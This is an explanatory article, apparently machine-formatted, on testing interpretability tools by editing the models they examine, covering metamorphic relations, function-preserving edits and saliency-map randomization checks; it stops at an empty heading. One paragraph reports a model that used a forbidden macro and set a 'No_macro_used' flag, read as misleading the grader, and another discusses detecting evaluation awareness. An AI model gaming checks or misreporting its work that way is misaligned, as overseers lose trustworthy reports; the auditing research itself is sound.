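# Testing Interpretability Tools by Editing the Model They Examine

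## What does an interpretability tool report, and why is it hard to check?

An interpretability tool is a program that examines a neural network and describes what goes on inside it. The description may be a heatmap laid over an image, a score, a list of features or an English sentence. People build such tools because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

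There is usually no known correct answer to check these descriptions against. One remedy is to change the network in a known way, run the tool again and see whether the description changes to match. The *subject model* is the network the tool examines, and the *report* is whatever the tool outputs about it.

### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

Most of the subject models in this literature are language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer does the same kind of arithmetic with its own constants, called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they differ from text to text.

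A layer does not replace the list of numbers it receives. It adds to it:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention, roughly, moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution, or add one from elsewhere, and run the remaining layers on the result.

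Seven kinds of tool recur in what follows:

- A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by how strongly the model's output would react to a small change in each.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations in order to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment.
- The logit lens puts activations from a middle layer straight through the model's final output step. The result is the words the model would predict if its computation stopped there.
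- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.
- An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers free-form questions about them.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that must rebuild the activation from those words.
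- Model diffing compares two versions of a model, for instance before and after some extra training, to find what changed between them.

Activation oracles and the describing half of an NLA are both *verbalizers*: language models that put another model's activations into words.

A report from any of these tools can mean either that some information is present in the activations or that the model uses that information to produce its output. Barez and colleagues stress this difference in their discussion of probes. A layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still detect it. Suppose a probe finds the sentiment of a sentence at layer 10, and a researcher deletes that information. The probe's reading should change, but the model's answer may not. An unchanged answer would not show that the probe was wrong about what layer 10 held.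 Anyone who tests a tool therefore has to decide which of the two claims they are testing.

### The missing answer key

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. (The term is unrelated to activation oracles.) Often the tester knows the right answer and compares the output with it, but for some programs nobody has a test oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network of roads or cables. The tester can easily confirm that every step of the path exists, but to confirm that no shorter path exists, they would have to solve the original problem again, presumably with another program that also needs testing.

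Machine learning made this *oracle problem* more common. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Datamorphic Testing* that the requirements for a face-recognition system amount to roughly "identify who the person is", which is far too vague to generate test cases from. Somebody usually knows who is in the photograph, though, whereas nobody knows what an interpretability tool should report. The correct report would be a true account of what the subject model's internals encode or cause, and a researcher who already had it would not need the tool.

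Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who built one of these tools, acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they generally lack ground truth for what an activation encodes. For example, they wanted to know whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested when its written output gave no sign of this, and they had no way to look up the answer.

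Researchers have several partial substitutes for an answer key. One is to check the statements in a report that concern the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this and found false statements at a substantial rate. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Statements about a text's general theme were accurate more often than statements about its details. This check covers only claims about the text, so it cannot show whether claims about the model's own reasoning are wrong at the same rate.

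Researchers can also test a tool on cases where they can anticipate what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such settings, and scores rose during NLA training, though sometimes only modestly (from 83% to 86% on a classification task). They caution that an ordinary language model that saw the full input would probably do well on all five. A tool could therefore score well by working out what the input was and guessing the rest. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread among existing verbalizers.

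Researchers can also compare a tool's report with explanations from human experts or a second tool. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines AI systems that run interpretability experiments on their own, argues that apparent agreement with human-written explanations can hide deeper problems in the evaluation. Experts' explanations are themselves hypotheses about the network and may be wrong. Barez and colleagues note that different saliency methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Such disagreement suggests that a method may be wrong, but it does not identify which one. Agreement between two tools is weak evidence when both use the same activations, because they may miss the same things.

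### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers found a way to test programs despite the oracle problem, and the standard example uses the sine function. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) ask in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* whether −0.5365 is a correct output for sin(12). Few people could say without consulting another sine program. But trigonometry guarantees that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing either correct value.

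The method goes back to a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and two co-authors. They considered it wasteful that testers studied only the tests a program failed, and proposed building new tests from the ones it passed. In one of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25 and correctly returns position 6. But a bug makes the program skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Searching for 18 and 40, the neighbors of 25, exposes the bug because the program finds neither.

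For the shortest path, where there is no answer to look up, they proposed running the program again with the start and end points swapped. If travel is possible in both directions, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a.

Testers had used mathematical identities before 1998. According to Segura and colleagues, Chen generalized the approach to relations of any kind, including inequalities. For example, a search engine should return at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword plus another. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google and got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation. A tester can check this without knowing how many matching pages there really are. Inequalities matter a good deal for interpretability because a tester can often predict which way a report should move but hardly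 ever by how much.

The formal definition is short. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, start from a program f that takes inputs from a set X and gives outputs in a set Y. A *metamorphic relation* is then a relation

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

that a correct program must satisfy. In words, R is a rule about n inputs and their n outputs taken together. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, constructs the follow-up inputs from them, runs f on all n, and checks whether the inputs and outputs jointly satisfy R. In the sine example n is 2, and the rule is that if x₂ = π − x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂).

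A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a program that violates it has a fault, but a program that satisfies it may still be wrong. For example, a program that is meant to compute sin(x) but returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). It fails a second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, but a program that always returns 1/√2 satisfies both. Catching that program takes a third relation, such as sin(−x) = −sin(x). Similarly, an interpretability tool that gives much the same plausible report whatever model it examines will pass any test that only requires reports to stay the same.

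### Treating the model as the input

When testers apply this method to language models, they usually treat the model as the program being tested and a text as its input. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that labels the sentiment of film reviews, where replacing "good" with "excellent" should not change the label. When testers apply the method to an interpretability tool, the tool is the program and the subject model is part of its input.

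Write T(M, x) for the report that tool T gives about model M as M processes text x. The tester makes an edited model M′ and compares T(M, x) with T(M′, x). The text can stay exactly the same, so a tool that merely reads the text and guesses has nothing new to go on. Four kinds of edit do most of the work in this literature:

- Ablation removes the contribution that a component, or a direction in the activations, makes to the computation.
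- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.
- Fact editing alters the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands.
- Narrow fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a single behavior until the model displays it.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model to flatter users about their poetry. After the training, a tool that claims to detect flattery should give different readings on poetry conversations and roughly the same readings on long division. The tester can check both without knowing what the correct report on the original model was.

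In the sine example, the relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a theorem, but it is an empirical guess that a given edit changes one thing inside a network and leaves the rest alone. When the report doesn't change as expected, the tool may be at fault, or the edit may not have done what the tester intended. Zheng and colleagues can say that a violation indicates a fault because their relations follow from what the program is supposed to do. A tester who edits neural networks can draw that conclusion only after measuring the effect of the edit without using the tool.

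Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied metamorphic relations to SHAP and LIME, two programs that score how much each input feature matters to a prediction. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best (16 for house prices and 27 for wine). One of their five relations says that when the tool names different top features for two models, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. When SHAP named different top features, this relation failed in 76% of cases for house prices and 66% for wine.

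Spieker and colleagues suspect that such differences often come from the explainer, in this case SHAP, rather than from the models. They also warn that a violation need not mean that the explainer has failed, and the divergent cases made up only 10 to 12% of the total. The models in each pair were trained separately, so nobody knew beforehand how their internals differed. Deliberately editing a model is meant to provide that knowledge.

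Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this kind of test in their study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they used three manipulations that should raise or lower it: comparing test transcripts with real use, rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic, and steering the model's activations. The NLA readings moved in the predicted direction each time. However, only the steering directly altered the model's computation. The other two manipulations changed the text, so a tool that bases its readings on the text could respond to them as well.

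These checks have become pressing because AI companies now consult interpretability tools before releasing a model. During the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers looked at a training transcript in which the model was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The model's written output didn't explain why, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. If that is accurate, it is evidence of deception that the written output alone could not confirm. But the NLA's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details of a text, and if this one was made up, the auditors may have read deception into a careless line of code. Anthropic again used interpretability analyses in its alignment assessment of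 the later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

An AI system may also build or operate the tool. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a coding agent that designs interpretable prediction models for tabular data. It proposes a change, scores the result on accuracy and on how well other AI agents can interpret it, and repeats. Using the resulting models, those agents did 8% to 73% better on a data-science benchmark than they did with standard interpretability tools. Other agents run the investigations themselves. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents sparse autoencoders to experiment with. The agents could design comparisons that rule out false leads, but they frequently misread their own measurements. A design loop that keeps any change that raises its score will do so whether or not the tool's reports become truer, so a tester cannot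 take the builder's score as evidence that the tool works.

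## What should happen to a report when the model is changed in a known way?

Before editing a model, a tester has to write down how the report should change, if at all. With a two-weight model, the tester can work this out by hand.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the subject model M computes f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the tool is meant to report how much each input contributes to the output. One common method, gradient times input, multiplies each input's value by the rate at which the output rises as that input rises. These rates make up the gradient, here (2, 3), so at x = (1, 1) the tool reports (2, 3).

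Now the tester sets the second weight to 0. The edited model M′ computes 2x₁, its gradient is (2, 0), and the report on the same input becomes (2, 0). The second number drops to zero because the model no longer uses x₂, and the first number stays at 2.

By contrast, a tool that reads only the input and returns (1, 1) gives the same report for both models. That report looks reasonable for the original model, where both inputs contribute, but it is wrong for the edited model, where x₂ contributes nothing. The tester can detect this error without having decided what the right report on M was.

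### Four relations

A report T(M, x) usually covers several matters. T_q(M, x) is the part about matter q, such as a score for flattery. Four relations cover most of what a tester can require of a report.

The *change relation* applies when an edit increases q:

T_q(M′, x) > T_q(M, x)

If the edit decreases q, the inequality reverses. If the edit worked, a violation means that the tool's reading of q did not follow a real change in q. The violation does not show the cause. The tool may ignore the model entirely, or it may read a layer that the edit did not reach. Passing is little evidence that the reported sizes are correct, because a tool that returned (200, 300) and then (200, 0) for the two-weight model would also pass.

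The *invariance relation* applies when an edit changes nothing that the report describes:

T(M′, x) = T(M, x)

In practice, the tester allows some tolerance for randomness in the tool. A violation beyond that tolerance means the report depends on something other than what it is supposed to describe. The tester still does not know which of the two reports is correct, if either.

The *locality relation* concerns the rest of the report after an edit that did change q. For every matter r that the edit left alone,

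T_r(M′, x) = T_r(M, x)

In the two-weight model, locality requires the first number to stay at 2. Violations of locality are the hardest to interpret. The tool may have spread a local change across its whole report, the edit may have altered r after all, or the tester may have misjudged what r is. Suppose the tool reports contributions as percentages of the output. Its report then goes from (40%, 60%) to (100%, 0%), so the first number changes even though the first weight did not. The tool is not at fault here, because a share of a total depends on both weights and the tester should not have required it to stay the same.

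The *reversal relation* needs three runs. The tester undoes the edit, which gives a model M″, and requires

T(M″, x) = T(M, x)

If the tester restores a saved copy of the weights, M″ is exactly M, so a lasting difference between the reports must come from the testing setup, such as a cached result or a change in the tool's software between runs. If the tester instead tries to cancel the edit with another edit, such as training the flattery away, a lasting difference may only mean that the second edit didn't fully reverse the first.

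### Why a test needs both change and sameness

Invariance, locality and reversal all require something in the report to stay the same, so a tool whose report doesn't depend on the model passes all three. Only the change relation can detect such a tool.

A model-diffing tool that always reports "the second model flatters users more" would pass every test in which the tester has added flattery to the second model, but it would fail when given two identical copies of a model.

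Tools that make little use of the model do turn up in practice, and several recent examples come from *weight readers*, which are programs, often language models, that take a network's weights and describe what the network does. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model for this purpose and at one stage saw its accuracy stick at 45%. The model had found a shortcut. It read a value directly from its input tokens and never learned to process the weight matrices. (After further training in stages and a good deal of debugging, a system that split the computation into steps reached 99%.)

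Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models and asked what each had learned to write. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one of the models had learned Python code and another Japanese in Latin letters. In all 15 it also correctly included the attention head that copies earlier text. So the part of the report about the attention head depended on the weights, but the answer "English" apparently did not. A single pass mark for the whole report would hide this difference, which is why the relations are written separately for each q.

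Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, got a similar split by editing one model. The subject was a small image classifier that Ahmed had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, four of them vehicles and six animals. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and named the dataset with 90% confidence. Ahmed then made two edits:

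- Moving the vehicle classes to different output positions left the network's accuracy at 82%. Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.
- Scrambling the values within each block of weights cut accuracy to 7.78%, below the 10% that guessing would give. Claude still answered "CIFAR-10", as a best guess, with confidence down to 45%.

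Claude's confidence moved in the right direction, but its answer stayed "CIFAR-10". Whether the answer should have changed is debatable, since a scrambled network still has the input size and ten outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier. But because it didn't change, the correct answer on the intact network is poor evidence that Claude had understood the weights. Ahmed ran each edit only once, so the exact confidence figures are not very reliable.

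### Edits that leave the function alone

To test invariance, a tester needs an edit that certainly changes nothing relevant. Neural networks offer some that are exact. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4. It contributes 4·ReLU(x) to the output. Change the two weights to 2 and 2, and it contributes

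2·ReLU(2x) = 4·ReLU(x)

Both versions give 12 at x = 3, and they agree for every other x, because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states the general rule that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged.

Gradient times input gives 12 at x = 3 for both versions. A tool that scored the unit's importance to the output by its outgoing weight would give 4 for one version and 2 for the other. The model's behavior is identical in both, so this tool's scores depend on the parameterization, the particular way the weights express the function.

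Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this requirement into an axiom for methods that divide a prediction among the input features. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. *Implementation invariance* then requires a method to give identical attributions for any two functionally equivalent networks. Their counterexample uses a pair of small networks:

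f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before applying the inner ReLU to x₁. This makes no difference when x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when x₁ is below 1. Yet at the input (3, 1), two established methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), give different attributions for f and g. Both work backward through the network using finite differences from a baseline input instead of gradients. Gradients obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps cancel out of the final answer, but finite differences generally don't obey it. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom is satisfied by SHAP and by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

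Plain gradients also satisfy the axiom, but they can fail a change relation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient-times-input report is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Deleting the ReLU unit makes the output 1 for every x, so the contribution of x drops from 1 to 0, but the report stays at 0. Integrated gradients, which they proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. It gives 1 before the deletion and 0 after it.

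It is reasonable to require implementation invariance of reports about behavior, but a mistake to require it of reports about internals. At x = 3, the rescaled ReLU unit has an activation of 6 and the original has 3, so a tool that reports activations should show the difference. Similarly, f and g above subtract 1 at different points, so a tool that describes the steps of a computation should describe f and g differently.

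Sometimes only the labels in the report should change. If a tester reorders a layer's hidden units along with the weights attached to them, the hidden activations appear in the new order but the model's outputs stay the same (*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, 2026). If the original report named unit 17 and that unit is now at position 42, the new report should name unit 42. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) proves that certain changes to a language model, such as reordering the attention heads in a layer, preserve its next-token predictions if the surrounding weights change to match.

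In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these edits on weight readers built to identify which of six shapes a small ReLU network draws. One reader, a simple classifier fitted to statistics of the weights, was correct on 96.7% of 120 test networks. When the researchers reordered each network's units and rescaled them by factors between 1/16 and 16, its accuracy fell to 24.2%. A second reader, designed to ignore the order of the units, fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. Guessing would score about 17%. The edited networks still drew the same shapes, to within rounding error, so both readers had been relying on the scale of the weights. When the researchers normalized the scale before computing the statistics, the first reader scored 97.5% with or without the edit.

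The relation has to hold for each individual report, because average accuracy can conceal a violation. In a larger test on networks that encode CIFAR-10 images, one function-preserving edit lowered the accuracy of a published reader called HiddenProbe only from 57.8% to 57.6%, but it changed 7.3% of the reader's individual predictions. The gains and losses nearly canceled.

### Changing the function while keeping the fingerprint

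A tool may pass every function-preserving test without working out what the model does. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, point out that a weight reader could succeed by recognizing *fingerprints*, regularities in the weights, such as their typical size, that happen to correlate with what a network does. If a function-preserving edit leaves the fingerprint intact, this reader gives the same correct answer as one that computes the network's output. Telling the two apart requires an edit that changes the function but keeps the fingerprint.

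Their edit swaps connections in the network's last layer. Suppose the output is 4h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two hidden activations. Swapping the weights gives h₁ + 4h₂. The layer still contains the same weights, so their total and overall size are unchanged, but when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 the output drops from 4 to 1. A tool that relies only on such summaries must repeat its old answer, while the tester can calculate the correct new answer exactly by running the edited network. This change relation is unusually precise because it specifies what the new report should be, not just the direction in which it should move.

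Kumar and Najan built small networks in which a fingerprint rule works well. A script that applied the rule scored 94.8% on the original networks. After the swap, the script gave the new class on only 5.7% of the inputs whose correct class had changed. They then gave the weights to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with room to reason at length. It gave the new class on 90.6% of the changed inputs and the old class on 1.0%. With its reasoning turned off, it did no better with the weights than without them. A preregistered replication on 24 new networks gave similar results, and a second language model's answers also followed the rewiring.

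On these networks, the readers' answers followed the function even though a shortcut was available. Each network had four inputs and eight hidden units, and the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. They found no naturally trained networks on which the test could separate the two explanations. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, they considered asking a reader to predict each network's accuracy after the swap, but the accuracy after swapping two random connections predicted it almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.975). A reader could have passed by lowering its estimate for any damaged network, without identifying which connections had moved, so a change relation is more informative when the prediction is specific to the edit.

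### Running the test

The relations fit into a procedure that is much the same for any tool:

1. Decide what the report is supposed to describe, and in particular whether it concerns information that the activations contain or information that the model uses.
2. Write down which relation each part of the report should satisfy, in which direction it should move, and how large a difference counts as a change.
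3. Save M and run the tool on it several times with a fixed set of inputs. Include inputs where the edit should matter and inputs where it should not.
4. Make the edit. Make a sham edit too, meaning a change of similar size that should not alter q.
5. Measure what the edits did, without using the tool.
6. Run the tool on the edited models with the same inputs and settings, again several times.
7. Discard the edits that failed step 5 and compare the remaining reports with the relations from step 2.
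8. Undo the edit and run the tool once more.

The repeats in steps 3 and 6 matter because many tools now contain a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. When Cha and colleagues asked two such models about identical weights more than once, pairs of answers disagreed 13% of the time for one model and 17% for the other.

Step 5 is the *manipulation check*, which must cover both what should have changed and what should not have. For a model fine-tuned to flatter users about their poetry, the tester would count flattering replies before and after fine-tuning, and check that the model still does long division equally well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends that anyone editing individual neurons or weights measure side effects on held-out cases and keep earlier versions so that edits can be undone.

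Tests that alter a program's input include a similar step. Zhu and colleagues attach an applicability condition to every transformation of a test input. For example, adding glasses to a photograph is a fair test of many face-recognition systems, but not of automated passport control, where travelers have to take their glasses off. A tester can usually tell whether such a condition holds by thinking about it, but has to measure the effect of an edit to the network itself, because an edit that looks large may do nothing. Kumar and Najan found that their rewiring changed no predictions in 8 of 60 CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can happen when the swapped units are inactive or duplicates of each other. For those eight networks, a tool that reported no change in behavior would have been right, but a tester who hadn't checked whether the predictions changed would have marked it wrong.

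Checking that the edit changed the model's behavior also matters when the report changes as predicted. Suppose fine-tuning fails to make a model more flattering, but the tool's flattery score rises anyway. A tester who skipped the check would count this as a success, when the tool is actually reacting to something else about the training, perhaps the topic of the examples.

The tester should carry out the check and apply its pass mark before looking at the reports, because seeing the reports first makes it tempting to discard edits that gave awkward results. Kumar and Najan committed to their criteria in writing before each run. When one criterion turned out to be badly calibrated, they wrote a new one and generated 24 new networks rather than adjust the old one on the same data.

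The manipulation check is hard to do well when a report concerns information that the activations contain but the model may not use. The tester can check an edit by watching the model's output if the report concerns what the model does, but a successful edit to unused information may leave the output unchanged. The tester then needs another way to check the edit, such as a separately trained probe, which is itself an interpretability tool and has its own errors. Edits whose effects follow from arithmetic, like the ReLU rescaling, avoid this problem, but few interesting edits are of that kind.

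### Earlier metamorphic tests of explanation methods

Two studies have applied metamorphic testing directly to explanation methods. In *One Step Further*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested seven programs that produce saliency maps for image classifiers. They started with images for which they partly knew the right answer, either because a box marked the main object or because they had inserted a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a classifier has learned to respond to. They then inserted another object, deleted one, or simplified the colors and detail of the background. None of these changes touched the main object, so a good saliency map should have stayed the same. The researchers scored the maps by how much regions overlapped. Across 877,324 altered images, a method called Grad-CAM gave the most reliable maps.

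All three operations test for sameness. A program that outlined the most prominent object in every photograph, without using the classifier, would do well on the images with boxes. The trigger images are a harder test for it because the right answer there depends on what the classifier has learned.

The Rashomon-set study by Spieker and colleagues includes relations that demand change. Besides the relation about models with different top features, it has four others, which the tools violated at these rates:

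| Relation | House prices, SHAP / LIME | Wine quality, SHAP / LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than altering the bottom-scored one | 6% / 6% | 26% / 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, altering it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% / 2% | 14% / 14% |
| Altering a feature with a score near zero changes neither the prediction nor the explanation much | 33% / 30% | 28% / 26% |
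| The effects of the top two features stand in the same ratio as their scores | 51% / 33% | 70% / 69% |

On the house-price data, altering the top-scored feature nearly always changed the prediction more than altering the bottom-scored one. Across all features, scores matched effects less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME (1 would be a perfect match). SHAP's top two scores were out of proportion to their features' effects about half the time. Roughly three in ten features with scores near zero still affected the prediction or the explanation. Spieker and colleagues partly explain this by noting that every feature may matter a little and that a feature may matter only in combination with others. They used 50 test inputs per dataset, and their results depend on how far they shifted each feature.

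Fan and colleagues altered images, while Spieker and colleagues altered input features and compared models they had trained separately. Neither study edited a model's internals to see whether the explanation changed accordingly. When the input is altered, a tool's explanation can change even if the tool doesn't use the model at all, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. Editing the model leaves the data unchanged, and the manipulation check measures the model's behavior separately, so any remaining error is much easier to trace to the tool.

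Editing a model could help answer a question that Spieker and colleagues left open. On wine quality, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically all 27 models and every test input. Either that feature dominates in every model or LIME tends to give the same answer for different models, and comparing the 27 models cannot settle which. A tester could take one of them and fix the feature at its average value inside the model, whatever the input. The edited model then provably ignores the feature, so the feature's LIME score should fall to about zero. If LIME still ranked it first, that would suggest LIME tends to repeat the same answer, and the agreement across the 27 models would be weak evidence that the feature matters to wine quality.

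## Can a tool produce convincing reports without depending on the model's weights?

The crudest way to edit a network is to replace all its weights with random numbers. Testers have to measure what most edits do, but there is little doubt about this one. It erases whatever the network learned in training and reduces an image classifier to guessing. A tool's report about what the network learned should therefore change a great deal. If it doesn't, the tool must be basing the report on something else, such as the input.

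### The 2018 tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They were worried that researchers judged saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. Besides plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, they tested several other methods, three of which matter here:

- Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map.
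- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

The main subject model was Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. The researchers also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran three tests:

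- *Cascading randomization* starts at the output layer and works down, giving each layer new random weights until nothing trained remains. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, with a new set of maps after each one.
- *Independent randomization* replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were, which helps to show which layers a map depends on.
- *Label shuffling* trains a second network on the same images with their labels randomly reassigned. The second network memorizes its training images (over 95% accuracy) but can only guess on new ones.

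Label shuffling differs from the other two tests because the second network is trained, but on labels that have no real relationship to the images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If a map looks the same after a network is trained on these random diagnoses, the original map did not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

They compared maps using two versions of rank correlation, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the direction of edges. To calibrate the four measures, they compared real maps with pure noise and got values close to zero on all of them.

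Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. For example, one network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird in one photograph was still recognizable in the maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and the maps' absolute values still correlated strongly with those of the original maps. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers.

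The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing program that marks sharp transitions in brightness. An edge detector uses no model at all, yet its output often outlines the very object that the classifier names, so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation. (Text-only baselines play a similar part in tests of verbalizers.)

Adebayo and colleagues found two reasons why maps of a random network can still resemble the input. The first is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input. Where a pixel is 0, the product is 0 whatever the weights are, so the map always shows the shape of a white digit on a black background. The second is that convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image. Take a network with a single 3×3 filter whose ReLU outputs are added up. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends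 only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

### What counts as a change?

Integrated gradients can pass or fail a randomization test depending on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose a map scores three pixels +5, −4 and 0 before the model's weights are randomized, and −5, +4 and 0 afterward. Evidence for the class has become evidence against it, but a tester who takes absolute values sees no change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, showing that the method passes cascading randomization when the signs are kept.

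Some of the remaining similarity between the maps from the trained and random networks is also correct. Integrated gradients usually uses an all-zero image as its baseline. A black background pixel already equals that baseline, so it gets zero attribution in both networks, and two maps of a digit should agree on the background.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the multiplication by computing integrated gradients with and without it. On a photograph, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. The researchers then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment, and similarity fell to about zero for both versions. The numbers that represent a token form no visible pattern,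 and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per token, so the positive and negative parts largely canceled. Because the same method looked insensitive on images and sensitive on text, a tester can't assume that a result from one kind of model holds for another.

A deeper problem is that noise does well on the test. When two patches have the same average brightness, their SSIM reduces to

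(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two patches with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.5, but two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and score about 0.005. The test treats low similarity after randomization as a good result, so a tool that returns random noise gets a nearly ideal score. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance isn't negative, no method can expect a lower score than one with zero covariance.

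Gradients in ReLU networks have statistics much like those of noise, so the plain gradient may have done well in 2018 partly because its maps are noisy, and not only because they depend on what the network learned. A tester could investigate this by also making an edit so small that it barely affects the model's predictions. If the map changes as much after the small edit as after full randomization, the change after randomization is little evidence of what the map depends on.

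Binder and colleagues also compared these results with those of a second test, in which they blurred patches of the image and checked whether the patches with the highest scores affected the prediction most. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the randomization test, the gradient methods had done better than Guided Backpropagation. The blurring test has its own weakness, since the classifier was not trained on such images, but the two tests disagree so much that it is hard to rank methods using either one alone.

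### What randomization leaves in place

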